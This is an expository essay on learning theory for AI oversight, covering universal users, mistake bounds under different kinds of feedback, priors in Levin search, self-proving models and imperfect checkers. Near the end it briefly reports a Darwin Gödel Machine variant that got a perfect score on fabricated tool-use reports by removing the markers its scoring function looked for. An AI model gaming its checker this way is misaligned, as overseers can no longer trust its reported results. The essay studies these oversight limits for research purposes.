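The best algorithms that Juba and Vempala cite make O(n²(b + log n)) mistakes. For the ten sensors, that is about 1,100 times an unstated constant, while enumeration could make 10³³ mistakes. Larger numbers in the messages lengthen the computation but do not add mistakes. The bound is polynomial in the length of the strategy rather than proportional to it, and Juba and Vempala regard the conjecture as settled.

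### The limits of right-or-wrong feedback

When replies are single bits, learning that a reply was wrong reveals the right one, but this is not true of longer replies. Let Y be the set of possible replies. Suppose the environment sends the same message in every round, and the server accepts exactly one reply, chosen in advance at random from Y. Each failure rules out only one reply, so a user that makes |Y|/3 attempts finds the right one with probability at most about 1/3.

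Juba and Vempala prove that for every user, some server forces at least |Y|/3 errors with probability at least 1/2, and at least |Y|/2 errors in the worst case. Their theorem covers any class of strategies in which, for each message and each reply, some strategy gives that reply to that message. They derive it from a broader result about servers with no common prior, meaning no shared expectation about how typical users behave.

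Even very simple strategies can form such a class. One example is the linear maps on 20-bit vectors, where each bit of the reply is the parity of some hidden subset of the incoming bits. Excluding the all-zero vector, there are 2²⁰ − 1 possible replies, and the user makes at least 524,288 errors in the worst case. If the user were told the right reply after each mistake, it would make at most 20 errors, because it could work out the reply to any sum of inputs it had already seen, and at most 20 inputs can arrive that are not sums of earlier ones.

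*Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (Geneson and Tang, 2024) compares learners that are shown the right answer after each guess with learners that are told only whether the guess was right. Suppose each answer has k possible values, and a learner that is shown the right answers makes at most M mistakes. When k is large, the best learner with right-or-wrong feedback makes at most about k ln k × M mistakes, and for some classes no learner can do much better. For k = 10, k ln k is about 23.

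The computation may grow much faster than the number of mistakes. The learner starts with one copy of a full-feedback learner. After each mistake, every copy that voted for the wrong answer splits into new copies, each updated as if a different answer were right. With k = 10 possible answers and a full-feedback learner that makes at most M = 20 mistakes, there could be up to 9²⁰ copies, or about 10¹⁹, although the combined learner makes at most about 460 mistakes.

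### Naming one wrong coordinate

Juba and Vempala then suppose that the user also learns the position of one wrong bit after each failure. A linear map on 20-bit vectors is a 20-by-20 table of 0s and 1s, and each row determines one bit of the reply. If bit 7 was wrong, its correct value is the opposite, which gives the user an equation about row 7.

The user's guess for row 7 satisfies all the earlier equations for that row but violates the new one, so the new equation does not follow from them. Each row has 20 unknowns, so after at most 20 such equations, Gaussian elimination determines the row completely. With 20 rows, the user makes at most 400 mistakes.

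| Feedback after a failure | 20-bit vectors | 100-bit vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was wrong | at least 524,288 errors | at least 6 × 10²⁹ errors |
| One bit that was wrong | at most 400 | at most 10,000 |
| The right reply | at most 20 | at most 100 |

Naming one bit out of 20 conveys little information, but it splits the problem into 20 small ones. Each round also takes only about n³ steps of computation. If each coordinate has q possible values instead of two, knowing that a value is wrong does not reveal the right one, so the number of mistakes rises by a factor of roughly q, ignoring logarithms.

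The same approach works for sessions with many rounds. If the sign identifies a round in which the user's message was unsatisfactory, the user can learn a memoryless strategy from that round alone. If the sign gives only a verdict on the whole session, Juba and Vempala obtain efficient users for sessions of about log log n rounds, which is about 5 when n is a billion.

### Strategies that are hard to learn

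Richer feedback about the reply cannot make every class learnable. An efficient universal user that makes few errors is also an efficient online learner, by the converse half of the equivalence. So the cryptographic assumptions that rule out efficient learners for classes such as Boolean formulas also rule out efficient universal users for them.

For example, if each session asks the user to decrypt one bit without knowing the key, the reply is a single bit, so pointing out which bit is wrong adds nothing to saying that the reply is wrong. Useful feedback would have to reveal something about how to reach the answer, such as the intermediate steps of the decryption.

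### Feedback on the steps of an answer

AI developers face the same choice between judging results and judging steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes outcome supervision, which gives one total score for a finished attempt, from process supervision, which scores each step. Training on human preferences between whole answers counts as outcome supervision.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of feedback on an answer with L steps, where each step has |S| possibilities and only one sequence is right. The paper measures difficulty as roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which earlier feedback can still leave the value of the next attempt uncertain. The last column gives the order of magnitude of this length for 10 steps with 100 possibilities each.

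| Feedback | Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | \|S\|ᴸ | 10²⁰ |
| Position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 1,000 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The full right answer | constant | constant |

As with the linear maps, the second row improves on the first because the learner can settle one step before starting the next. The guarantees assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the feedback is not systematically misleading, and that the true description of the task is among the learner's hypotheses. They also don't account for computing time. In theory, the algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback, and there may be exponentially many. The version that Xu and colleagues ran instead uses a language model to propose a few hypotheses. It earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship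 and Minesweeper.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two steps and d unknown parameters in which a learner given only outcome feedback (the total reward) needs a number of attempts exponential in d. A learner that sees the reward for each step can come within ε of the best strategy in about d²/ε² attempts. The paper also proves that outcome feedback is enough when a single mix of situations covers everything that any candidate strategy would encounter. But the general algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem for which the paper gives no efficient method, so it too may reduce the number of attempts and still be infeasible to run.

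*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training a model to judge final answers can also improve its judgment of individual steps. The result depends on the starting model. One distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging final answers but later got worse at judging steps. A developer using this method would therefore have to test the step judgments separately.

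### Learning to check reasoning

An overseer can also train the verifier by online learning. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a learned verifier that reads a chain of reasoning and decides whether each step follows. After each prediction, an expert reveals the first wrong step. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake if it rejects a correct one.

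With 2²⁰ candidate verifiers, one of them perfect, a majority vote of the candidates that feedback hasn't ruled out makes at most 20 mistakes. If the verifier may never accept a wrong step (a soundness mistake), it has to reject everything that any remaining candidate rejects, and it can make 1,048,575 mistakes. This happens when each candidate rejects a different chain of reasoning and accepts all others. If the verifier may make one soundness mistake, it can accept everything in that class until its first mistake, which identifies the right candidate, so it makes at most one mistake in total. For any other class of that size, allowing one soundness mistake reduces the total to at most 1,447.

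A good verifier can greatly improve a weak generator. A model that produces a correct next step half the time would complete a 20-step argument correctly about once in a million attempts. If an accurate verifier checks each step, 11 attempts per step are enough to complete the argument with 99 per cent probability.

Balcan and colleagues also show that the verifier generally has to train on what happens after its own mistakes. In their counterexample, wrongly rejecting a step makes the generator start proposing a particular wrong step. Transcripts made with a perfect verifier never contain this behavior, so a verifier trained only on them is unprepared for it.

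These results extend mistake bounds to AI reasoning, though they concern learning a verifier rather than communicating with an unknown server. They assume that the expert is reliable and that the class contains a perfect verifier. The bounds limit mistakes, not computation, so a majority vote over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ verifiers would be as infeasible as the halving algorithm.

### Applying the equivalence to AI oversight

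Juba and Vempala wrote about computers and communication protocols, so any application to AI oversight is an inference. If the learner is an AI model in training, each session is one task, and an overseer supplies the signs, the theorem would limit the number of failures without anyone having to specify the right behaviour in advance, but most real oversight does not meet its conditions.

The feedback an overseer can give depends on the task. A proof checker can identify a failed step with very little computation, and a programmer can often name the faulty function. In an obfuscated argument, both sides may know there is an error, but neither can locate it. The overseer can then say only that the answer is wrong, and the lower bounds are worst for this kind of feedback.

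Designers can sometimes change a task so that it produces better feedback. In his 2013 survey *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba considers a device on a network whose packet format has changed. The Internet Protocol does not confirm that a packet arrived, so the device cannot tell whether it is using the right format. Juba adds feedback from a second protocol that acknowledges messages, along with a short tag that shows whether the receiver decoded a packet correctly. The device then searches only among short patches to the old format. He concludes that very little can be learned from success-or-failure signals, and recommends finding out what richer feedback can feasibly be collected in a real problem.

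Reliable sensing is probably the hardest condition to meet. If an overseer approves a plausible but wrong answer, a conservative learner keeps its strategy and can repeat the error indefinitely. If the overseer rejects a correct answer, the learner can discard the right strategy. Geneson and Tang show that a learner can tolerate up to η wrong verdicts if it is allowed about k ln k × (M + η) mistakes. This helps if the overseer errs a limited number of times, but an overseer who misjudges 1 per cent of all tasks gives an ever-growing number of wrong verdicts.

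A strategy for writing research reports is also much more complex than a linear threshold function, and the number of possible replies is enormous. The |Y|/3 bound is too pessimistic here because it assumes that only one reply is acceptable. If one reply in a thousand were acceptable, random guessing would take about a thousand tries on average to find one.

When questions have many acceptable answers, a learner told only whether its answer is right or wrong can fail repeatedly on the same question, as *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) notes. Developers often have a sample answer instead, with no verdict on the model's own. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) shows that a learner given only sample answers may keep making avoidable errors at a constant rate, even with only two hypotheses, unless the hypothesis class fits the acceptable answers in a strict sense.

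AI agents also work over many rounds. In Geneson and Tang's bounds, if each answer has k possible values, the factor rises from about k ln k to about kʳ ln k when one verdict covers r answers. With k = 10 and r = 5, it rises from about 23 to about 230,000. An agent that takes hundreds of steps would need feedback on individual steps, or some other information about which strategies are likely to work.

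Finally, the theorem assumes that a failure in one session leaves the next one unaffected, but an agent that deletes a database changes every later task that uses it. A limit of 400 errors is useful only where the overseer can tolerate that many. This restricts the approach to oversight settings like the one in the debate safety case, where a few wrong answers cannot do serious harm.

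## Priors and trained models that shorten the search

A searcher that gets little feedback can still finish quickly if it tries likely candidates first. Its prior is its starting probability distribution over candidates. If it draws candidates at random from the prior and the right one has probability p, it needs 1/p draws on average. Levin's search has a brute-force factor of 2ˡ because it gives a program of l bits a probability of 2⁻ˡ.

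A good prior can greatly shorten the search for the ten-character header that PostScript printers expect. A blind guess at its 80 bits has a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of being right. A user whose designer had read a few printer manuals might give the header a probability of 1 in 100, which in effect supplies 73 of the 80 bits. That user needs about 100 tries, which take a tenth of a second at a thousand tries a second.

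### When user and server have compatible beliefs

Juba and Sudan used this idea to get around the enumeration bottleneck. They describe a server by a distribution Q over the users its designer meant to serve, and by T, the average time that a user drawn from Q takes to reach its goal. The user has its own prior P over the strategies that a typical server might accept. The overlap a of the two priors is the sum, over all strategies, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Here is an invented example for a printer:

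| Opening message | User's prior P | Server's prior Q | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| PostScript header | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PDF header | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Manufacturer's own code | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The overlap is 0.3. Juba and Sudan prove that for any prior P that a computer can sample efficiently, some universal user reaches its goal in time polynomial in the input size and in T/a. Like their earlier universal user, it checks each answer with an interactive proof, but it samples strategies from P instead of going through a list.

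At most a/2 of the server's prior can fall on users that take longer than 2T/a steps, since otherwise the average would exceed T. The two priors share a total probability of a, so at least a/2 of the user's prior falls on strategies that succeed within 2T/a steps. The user therefore needs about 2/a draws of up to 2T/a steps each, or about 4T/a² steps in all, which is the main part of the bound. Because T and a are unknown, the user has to try increasing time limits, which adds logarithmic factors, and the proofs add a polynomial factor.

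If T is 1,000 steps and the overlap a is 1 in 100, 4T/a² is 40 million steps. If a is 2⁻⁸⁰, it is about 6 × 10⁵¹. The theorem is therefore consistent with the lower bound for password-protected servers. If Q contains only the user that knows the password, the overlap with anyone else's prior is tiny. If Q contains users with every possible password, the overlap may be large, but T is enormous because nearly all of those users fail.

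Server designers can improve both numbers. Juba and Sudan construct a server that quickly serves exponentially many kinds of user, each of which asks its questions in the form of a different problem. Each user first names its problem in a fixed notation, and the server translates the user's questions into the form it uses. Juba and Sudan compare this to a laptop's USB port, where a device identifies itself and the laptop looks up the right instructions.

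The theorem removes the overhead of enumeration when the priors overlap, but the server still needs infeasible computation. It must be able to solve the problems the theorem covers, which are PSPACE-complete problems or others with suitable competitive proofs.

### Combining priors

A user that cannot choose between two priors can toss a coin before each draw to decide which one to use. Every strategy then keeps at least half the probability that either prior gave it, so the search needs at most twice as many draws as with the better prior alone. In Juba and Sudan's setting, the overlap a may halve, so the bound above, which grows with 1/a², may rise about fourfold. Juba and Sudan guarantee only that the increase is a constant factor.

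Mixing 1,000 priors equally multiplies the number of draws by at most 1,000, which is equivalent to adding ten bits to the length of the right strategy. This is small compared with the 73 bits a good prior saved in the printer example. But mixing cannot help if every prior in the mixture gives the right strategy a negligible probability.

### Why some common prior is necessary

Juba and Vempala show that a user cannot work quickly with a whole class of servers unless a single prior suits all of them. Suppose that for every distribution over strategies, the class contains some server with which a randomly drawn strategy has at most an ε chance of making progress within t steps. Then a user that runs strategies one after another, for at most t steps each, must run at least 1/(ε(1 + 1/δ)) of them to have a probability δ of making progress with each server in the class. If δ is 1/2 and ε is one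 in a million, the user needs more than 333,000 strategies.

The proof uses a game in which one player picks a strategy and the other picks a server. By assumption, the second player has a good reply to every random mixture of strategies. The minimax theorem then gives a single random mixture of servers against which every strategy has at most an ε chance of success. The user learns a little about which server it faces from each failure, but its total chance of success after trying k strategies is at most kε/(1 − kε). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

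The result also covers adaptive users, provided the servers look alike until the user makes progress. The earlier bound of |Y|/3 errors is the special case where a random reply is right with probability 1/|Y|. A user that receives informative feedback before it succeeds can do better, as the learner of linear threshold strategies does. Without such feedback, a fast universal user must start with a prior that suits the whole class, and the theorem doesn't show how to find one.

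### Reusing earlier solutions

Priors can come from experience with earlier problems. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) extends Levin's search to a sequence of tasks. The system stores every program that has solved a task. On each new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half on programs that start from scratch. As with a mixture of two priors, an unhelpful earlier solution slows the search by little more than a factor of two. The opening instructions of a program can also redirect the search for the rest of it, by copying and editing stored code or by changing the probabilities of later instructions.

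Schmidhuber tested the system on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 discs. A short recursive program generates all the moves, so it makes sense to search for the program instead of the moves. But the system could not solve the puzzle with more than three discs within a week on a personal computer.

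He then started it on 30 easier tasks, writing n 1s followed by n 2s for each n from 1 to 30. It solved these in about 0.3 days. Within about three more days it found a program that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of discs, and it ran that program on every case up to 30 discs. In four days it tested about 94 billion program beginnings.

The first three of the final program's ten instructions made the other seven easier to find. They raise the probability of every instruction in the earlier program for 1s and 2s, which also used recursion. With that help, the complete program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Without it, the seven instructions that solve the puzzle had a probability of only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. From these probabilities, Schmidhuber concludes that the easier tasks sped up the search "by a factor of 1000 or so". He did not time an untrained run, which he estimates would have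 taken several years.

The experiment shows that earlier solutions can help a great deal when someone chooses suitable earlier tasks. Schmidhuber chose the preparatory tasks to teach recursion and raised the starting probabilities of some instructions by hand. Within the first set of tasks, the general solution found at the sixth task did not benefit from the first five. Each new problem must also be close enough to what the system has already learned. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits set by physics, could take less than a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but that no computer built in the next few centuries could find a 300-bit one.

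### Searching a tree with a learned policy

A neural network can supply the prior one step at a time. In a puzzle, a policy gives each available move a probability, and the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) adapted Levin's search to this setting. Its algorithm, Levin tree search, always extends the sequence with the lowest d/π, where d is the sequence's length and π is its probability.

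Dividing by π favours likely sequences, and multiplying by d keeps the search from following a single one forever. Suppose that half the probability goes to a branch that continues endlessly with no further choices. Every position on it has probability 1/2, so a search guided only by probability would never try a sequence with probability 1/4.

If some solution has length d and probability π, Levin tree search examines at most d/π positions before it finds a solution. Let c be the lowest value of d/π among the solutions. When the search reaches a solution with this value, every sequence it has examined has a length of at most c times its probability. The probabilities of the branches add up to at most 1, so their total length is at most c, and the number of positions examined is at most that total length.

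The bound depends heavily on the quality of the policy. With four possible moves at each step, it works out as follows:

| Probability of each right move | 40-move solution | 100-move solution |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no knowledge) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10⁶² |
| 50% | 4 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10³² |
| 90% | 2,700 | 3.8 million |
| 99% | 60 | 270 |

Search time still grows exponentially with solution length, but a good policy makes the base small enough that long solutions become feasible to find.

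Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares that is PSPACE-hard in general. With a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 positions per level, the search solved 88 levels. With a trained network as the policy, it solved all 1,000 and examined an average of about 6,600 positions per level. The network alone, given one attempt per level, solved 669. Search with the network also solved levels harder than any the network had solved in training, because the search made up for the network's weaker guidance on them.

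Training the network took 3.5 billion steps, about 500 times as many as the search needed for the whole test, so it is worthwhile only if the network is used on many similar problems. LAMA, a conventional planner with no training, also solved every level and examined fewer than half as many positions in total, so such a search can be feasible without a learned prior.

A trained policy can also give a necessary move almost no chance. Orseau and colleagues suggest mixing it with the uniform policy, which ensures that the search is never more than twice as slow as a uniform one. In their experiment, adding 1 per cent of random noise to each move reduced the total work by about a quarter. The mixture still guarantees eventual success on every solvable problem. But where the network has learned nothing useful, the search falls back on trying everything, so the guarantee is as computationally impractical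 as before.

Changing the search order cannot, in general, improve on d/π. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) proves that for every policy, there are problems on which any search algorithm must examine about that many positions. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower bound for Levin tree search itself that is nearly tight on uniform binary trees. Further gains require a better policy or other knowledge of the problem.

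Knowing where a solution divides into parts can shorten the search. For the 40-move solution with a 50 per cent chance for each right move, a search given three positions along the way, ten moves apart, could solve four short problems instead. That would take at most 4 × 10 × 2¹⁰ positions, or about 41,000 instead of 4 × 10¹³. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, train a component that suggests promising places to restart the search without generating explicit subgoals. Their methods handled complex environments in which searches based on explicit subgoals failed.

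A language model can also serve as the policy. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, treat each step of a model's reasoning as a move and guide Levin tree search with the probability the model gives that step. Other methods ask the model to grade each partial solution, which takes extra queries. With a fixed number of queries, Levin tree search was about as accurate as the alternatives or more accurate across three kinds of task and four models.

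The guarantee is weaker here for two reasons. First, a language model offers too many possible next steps for the search to consider them all, so it samples a few and can permanently lose the right one. If each right step has a 10 per cent chance of being sampled and the search samples five candidates at each step, it keeps a particular ten-step solution in about one of every 7,500 attempts. Second, the bound applies to the time needed to reach any finished answer, and the first one reached may be wrong.

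### How much past data can help

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) ask how much training can speed up a universal solver. They assume a checker is available, as in theorem proving or writing code that has to pass tests. With a checker, a universal solver will eventually find an answer even without training, so they measure the value of past data by the time it saves.

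One measure of a solution's difficulty is T/ν, where T is the number of steps that lead to it and ν is the probability that the solver takes those steps. Suppose a program has to find an n-bit key. If it guesses the first k bits and searches the rest, it takes only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, but it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. T/ν is 2ⁿ whatever k is, so guessing doesn't make the search easier by this measure.

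If past data raise the probability of a solution from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻⁷, they shorten its description by 73 bits and make the search 2⁷³ times faster. In general, the logarithm of the speed-up equals the information that the data and the solution share. Ten bits of relevant advice in a prompt can likewise make a search 1,024 times faster, cutting it from 17 hours to one minute.

Achille and Soatto also prove that if the same process generates the past tasks and the new one, the speed-up is at most 2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. For a process with a 20-bit description, the speed-up is at most about a million-fold, however many examples the solver sees. Training is therefore most valuable in a world with many separate facts to learn. If tasks came from a prior that merely favoured short programs, old solutions would almost never help with new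 ones.

For human text, Achille and Soatto rely on Hilberg's law, an empirical finding that the information shared by two successive passages of n words grows roughly like n^0.8, without limit. If solutions behave like such text, longer ones gain more from training. The formula suggests about 100,000 training tokens (word fragments) for solutions of 10,000 tokens, which they call a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch.

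The link between information and speed follows almost directly from how Achille and Soatto define search time, so most of the theory's predictions depend on whether Hilberg's law applies to solutions of new problems. The theory also limits what training could achieve without showing that a practical training method gets close to that limit. For example, a short program could find a secret encryption key from the public key by exhaustive search. In the idealised measure that Achille and Soatto use for their limits, the two keys therefore share all their information and the possible speed-up is enormous, but no feasible learner can extract that information unless the cipher is weak.

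Achille and Soatto warn that a model with enough computing power may reach high accuracy through brute force without learning anything that transfers. They call such models savants, and recommend measuring success per unit of computation. This is the relevant measure for the guarantees discussed here, because a solver that succeeds only by brute force fails as soon as the problems become longer.

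### Models that prove their answers

A trained model can also serve as the honest prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models that answer a question and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. Slides from an MIT course give the soundness condition: for every input, every wrong answer and every dishonest prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ. The model only has to give a correct answer and prove it on most inputs drawn from some distribution.

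Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84 is a short proof. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid proof of this kind, so δ is zero in this example.

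*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* proposes two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts. According to a summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes, a version of transcript learning with intermediate working gave a correct answer with a valid proof for 96 per cent of inputs.

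The arrangement moves the cost of the classic interactive proof from completeness on every input to an average over familiar inputs:

| | Classic interactive proof | Trained prover with a fixed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | Honest prover succeeds on every input | Model succeeds on most familiar inputs |
| False claims | Verifier rejects, whoever the prover is | The same |
| Honest prover's computation | May be infeasible | Training, then one run of the model per question |

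This is a good exchange for oversight. If an ordinary model is right 99 per cent of the time, the user can't tell which answers are wrong, whereas the user of a self-proving model sees the verifier reject its failures. The self-proving model may fail nearly every time on unfamiliar inputs, but the answers the verifier accepts remain as reliable as before.

Training does not make every proof system practical. Transcript learning needs accepted conversations, so somebody must already be able to run an honest prover on the training inputs. Learning from the verifier's feedback avoids this, but the model can learn only if some of its attempts are accepted. If each early attempt has a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of acceptance, the model will almost certainly have nothing to learn from. Somebody also has to design the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-built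 verifiers, and explores learned ones. A learned verifier can handle tasks that nobody knows how to formalise, but its soundness then depends on training too.

### Checking what a learner has found

The claim to check may also be about a whole trained model. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues introduced PAC verification, where an untrusted learner proposes a hypothesis and a verifier decides whether it is approximately the best available. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains that the aim is for checking to use far fewer resources than learning from scratch. The work concerns agnostic learning, in which the learner only has to come close to the best hypothesis in the class, even if none is perfect.

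A modest number of random examples is enough to measure the error of a single hypothesis. Showing that no other hypothesis in the class does much better is harder and may require the prover's help.

For parity functions on uniformly random inputs, a verifier can sometimes confirm that a proposed parity fits the labels best by measuring only how often it agrees with them. Any two different parities differ on half of all inputs, so if the proposed parity agrees with 90 per cent of the labels, any other can agree with at most 60 per cent. If the proposed parity agrees with only 55 per cent, another might agree with up to 95 per cent, and the verifier needs more evidence.

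Finding a parity function from noisy random examples appears infeasible, but a learner that can choose which inputs are labelled can find it efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues use this difference in a protocol for functions that a few parities determine, where the prover chooses its inputs and the verifier needs only random examples. They also construct a class of functions for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning, so a prover does not always help.

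PAC verification therefore means the verifier doesn't have to do the infeasible search, but the honest prover still needs a feasible way to learn. The guarantee also covers only average error, so a verified hypothesis may be wrong on every input of some rare type. A self-proving model, by contrast, has to prove each answer separately.

### Language models and proof checkers

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are fixed verifiers for mathematics and software. Language models can now prove theorems well enough to use these assistants on the compiled code of widely used libraries and on open problems, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's Lean proofs of the new 3-SAT algorithms showed in October 2026.

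The 14 million tokens it took to find Anthropic's core algorithm give a rough idea of how good the model's prior was. If the successful line of reasoning took 100,000 tokens, the model could have made only about 140 attempts of that length. Unless the model was very lucky, its chance of success per attempt was not much lower than 1 in 140. A blind search for an argument that takes 1,000 bits to write down would need about 10³⁰¹ attempts.

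This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the model, and one success does not establish a success rate. No theorem predicts which true statements such a model will prove. If it fails, the statement may be false, or it may have a short proof to which the model assigns low probability. Researchers can therefore only estimate completeness empirically, from similar problems, while soundness still depends on the proof checker.

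### When the checker makes mistakes

All these methods find candidates that the checker accepts. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong ones, a better search may simply find those sooner. Suppose the checker accepts one wrong candidate in a million and every right one. The chance that the first accepted candidate is right then depends on the prior:

| Probability of a right candidate per draw | Chance that the first accepted one is right |
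|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

A good prior therefore makes an answer that passes an imperfect checker more likely to be right, because the search ends before it has tried many wrong candidates. On harder problems, where right candidates are rarer, most of the answers the same checker accepts may be wrong.

The table assumes that wrong candidates do not get better at passing the check. Training breaks this assumption because it reinforces whatever the checker accepts. For example, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment on fabricated reports of tool use, the variant with the perfect score had removed the markers that the scoring function searched for.

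A proof assistant is much harder to fool in this way because it checks every step and the model cannot edit it. However, a strong prover can still exploit a gap in the specification.

Repeating the check helps only when the errors are independent, as they are for an interactive verifier that draws new random questions each time. If a person accepts an answer because it is persuasively written, asking them to reread it 20 times may not change their judgment.
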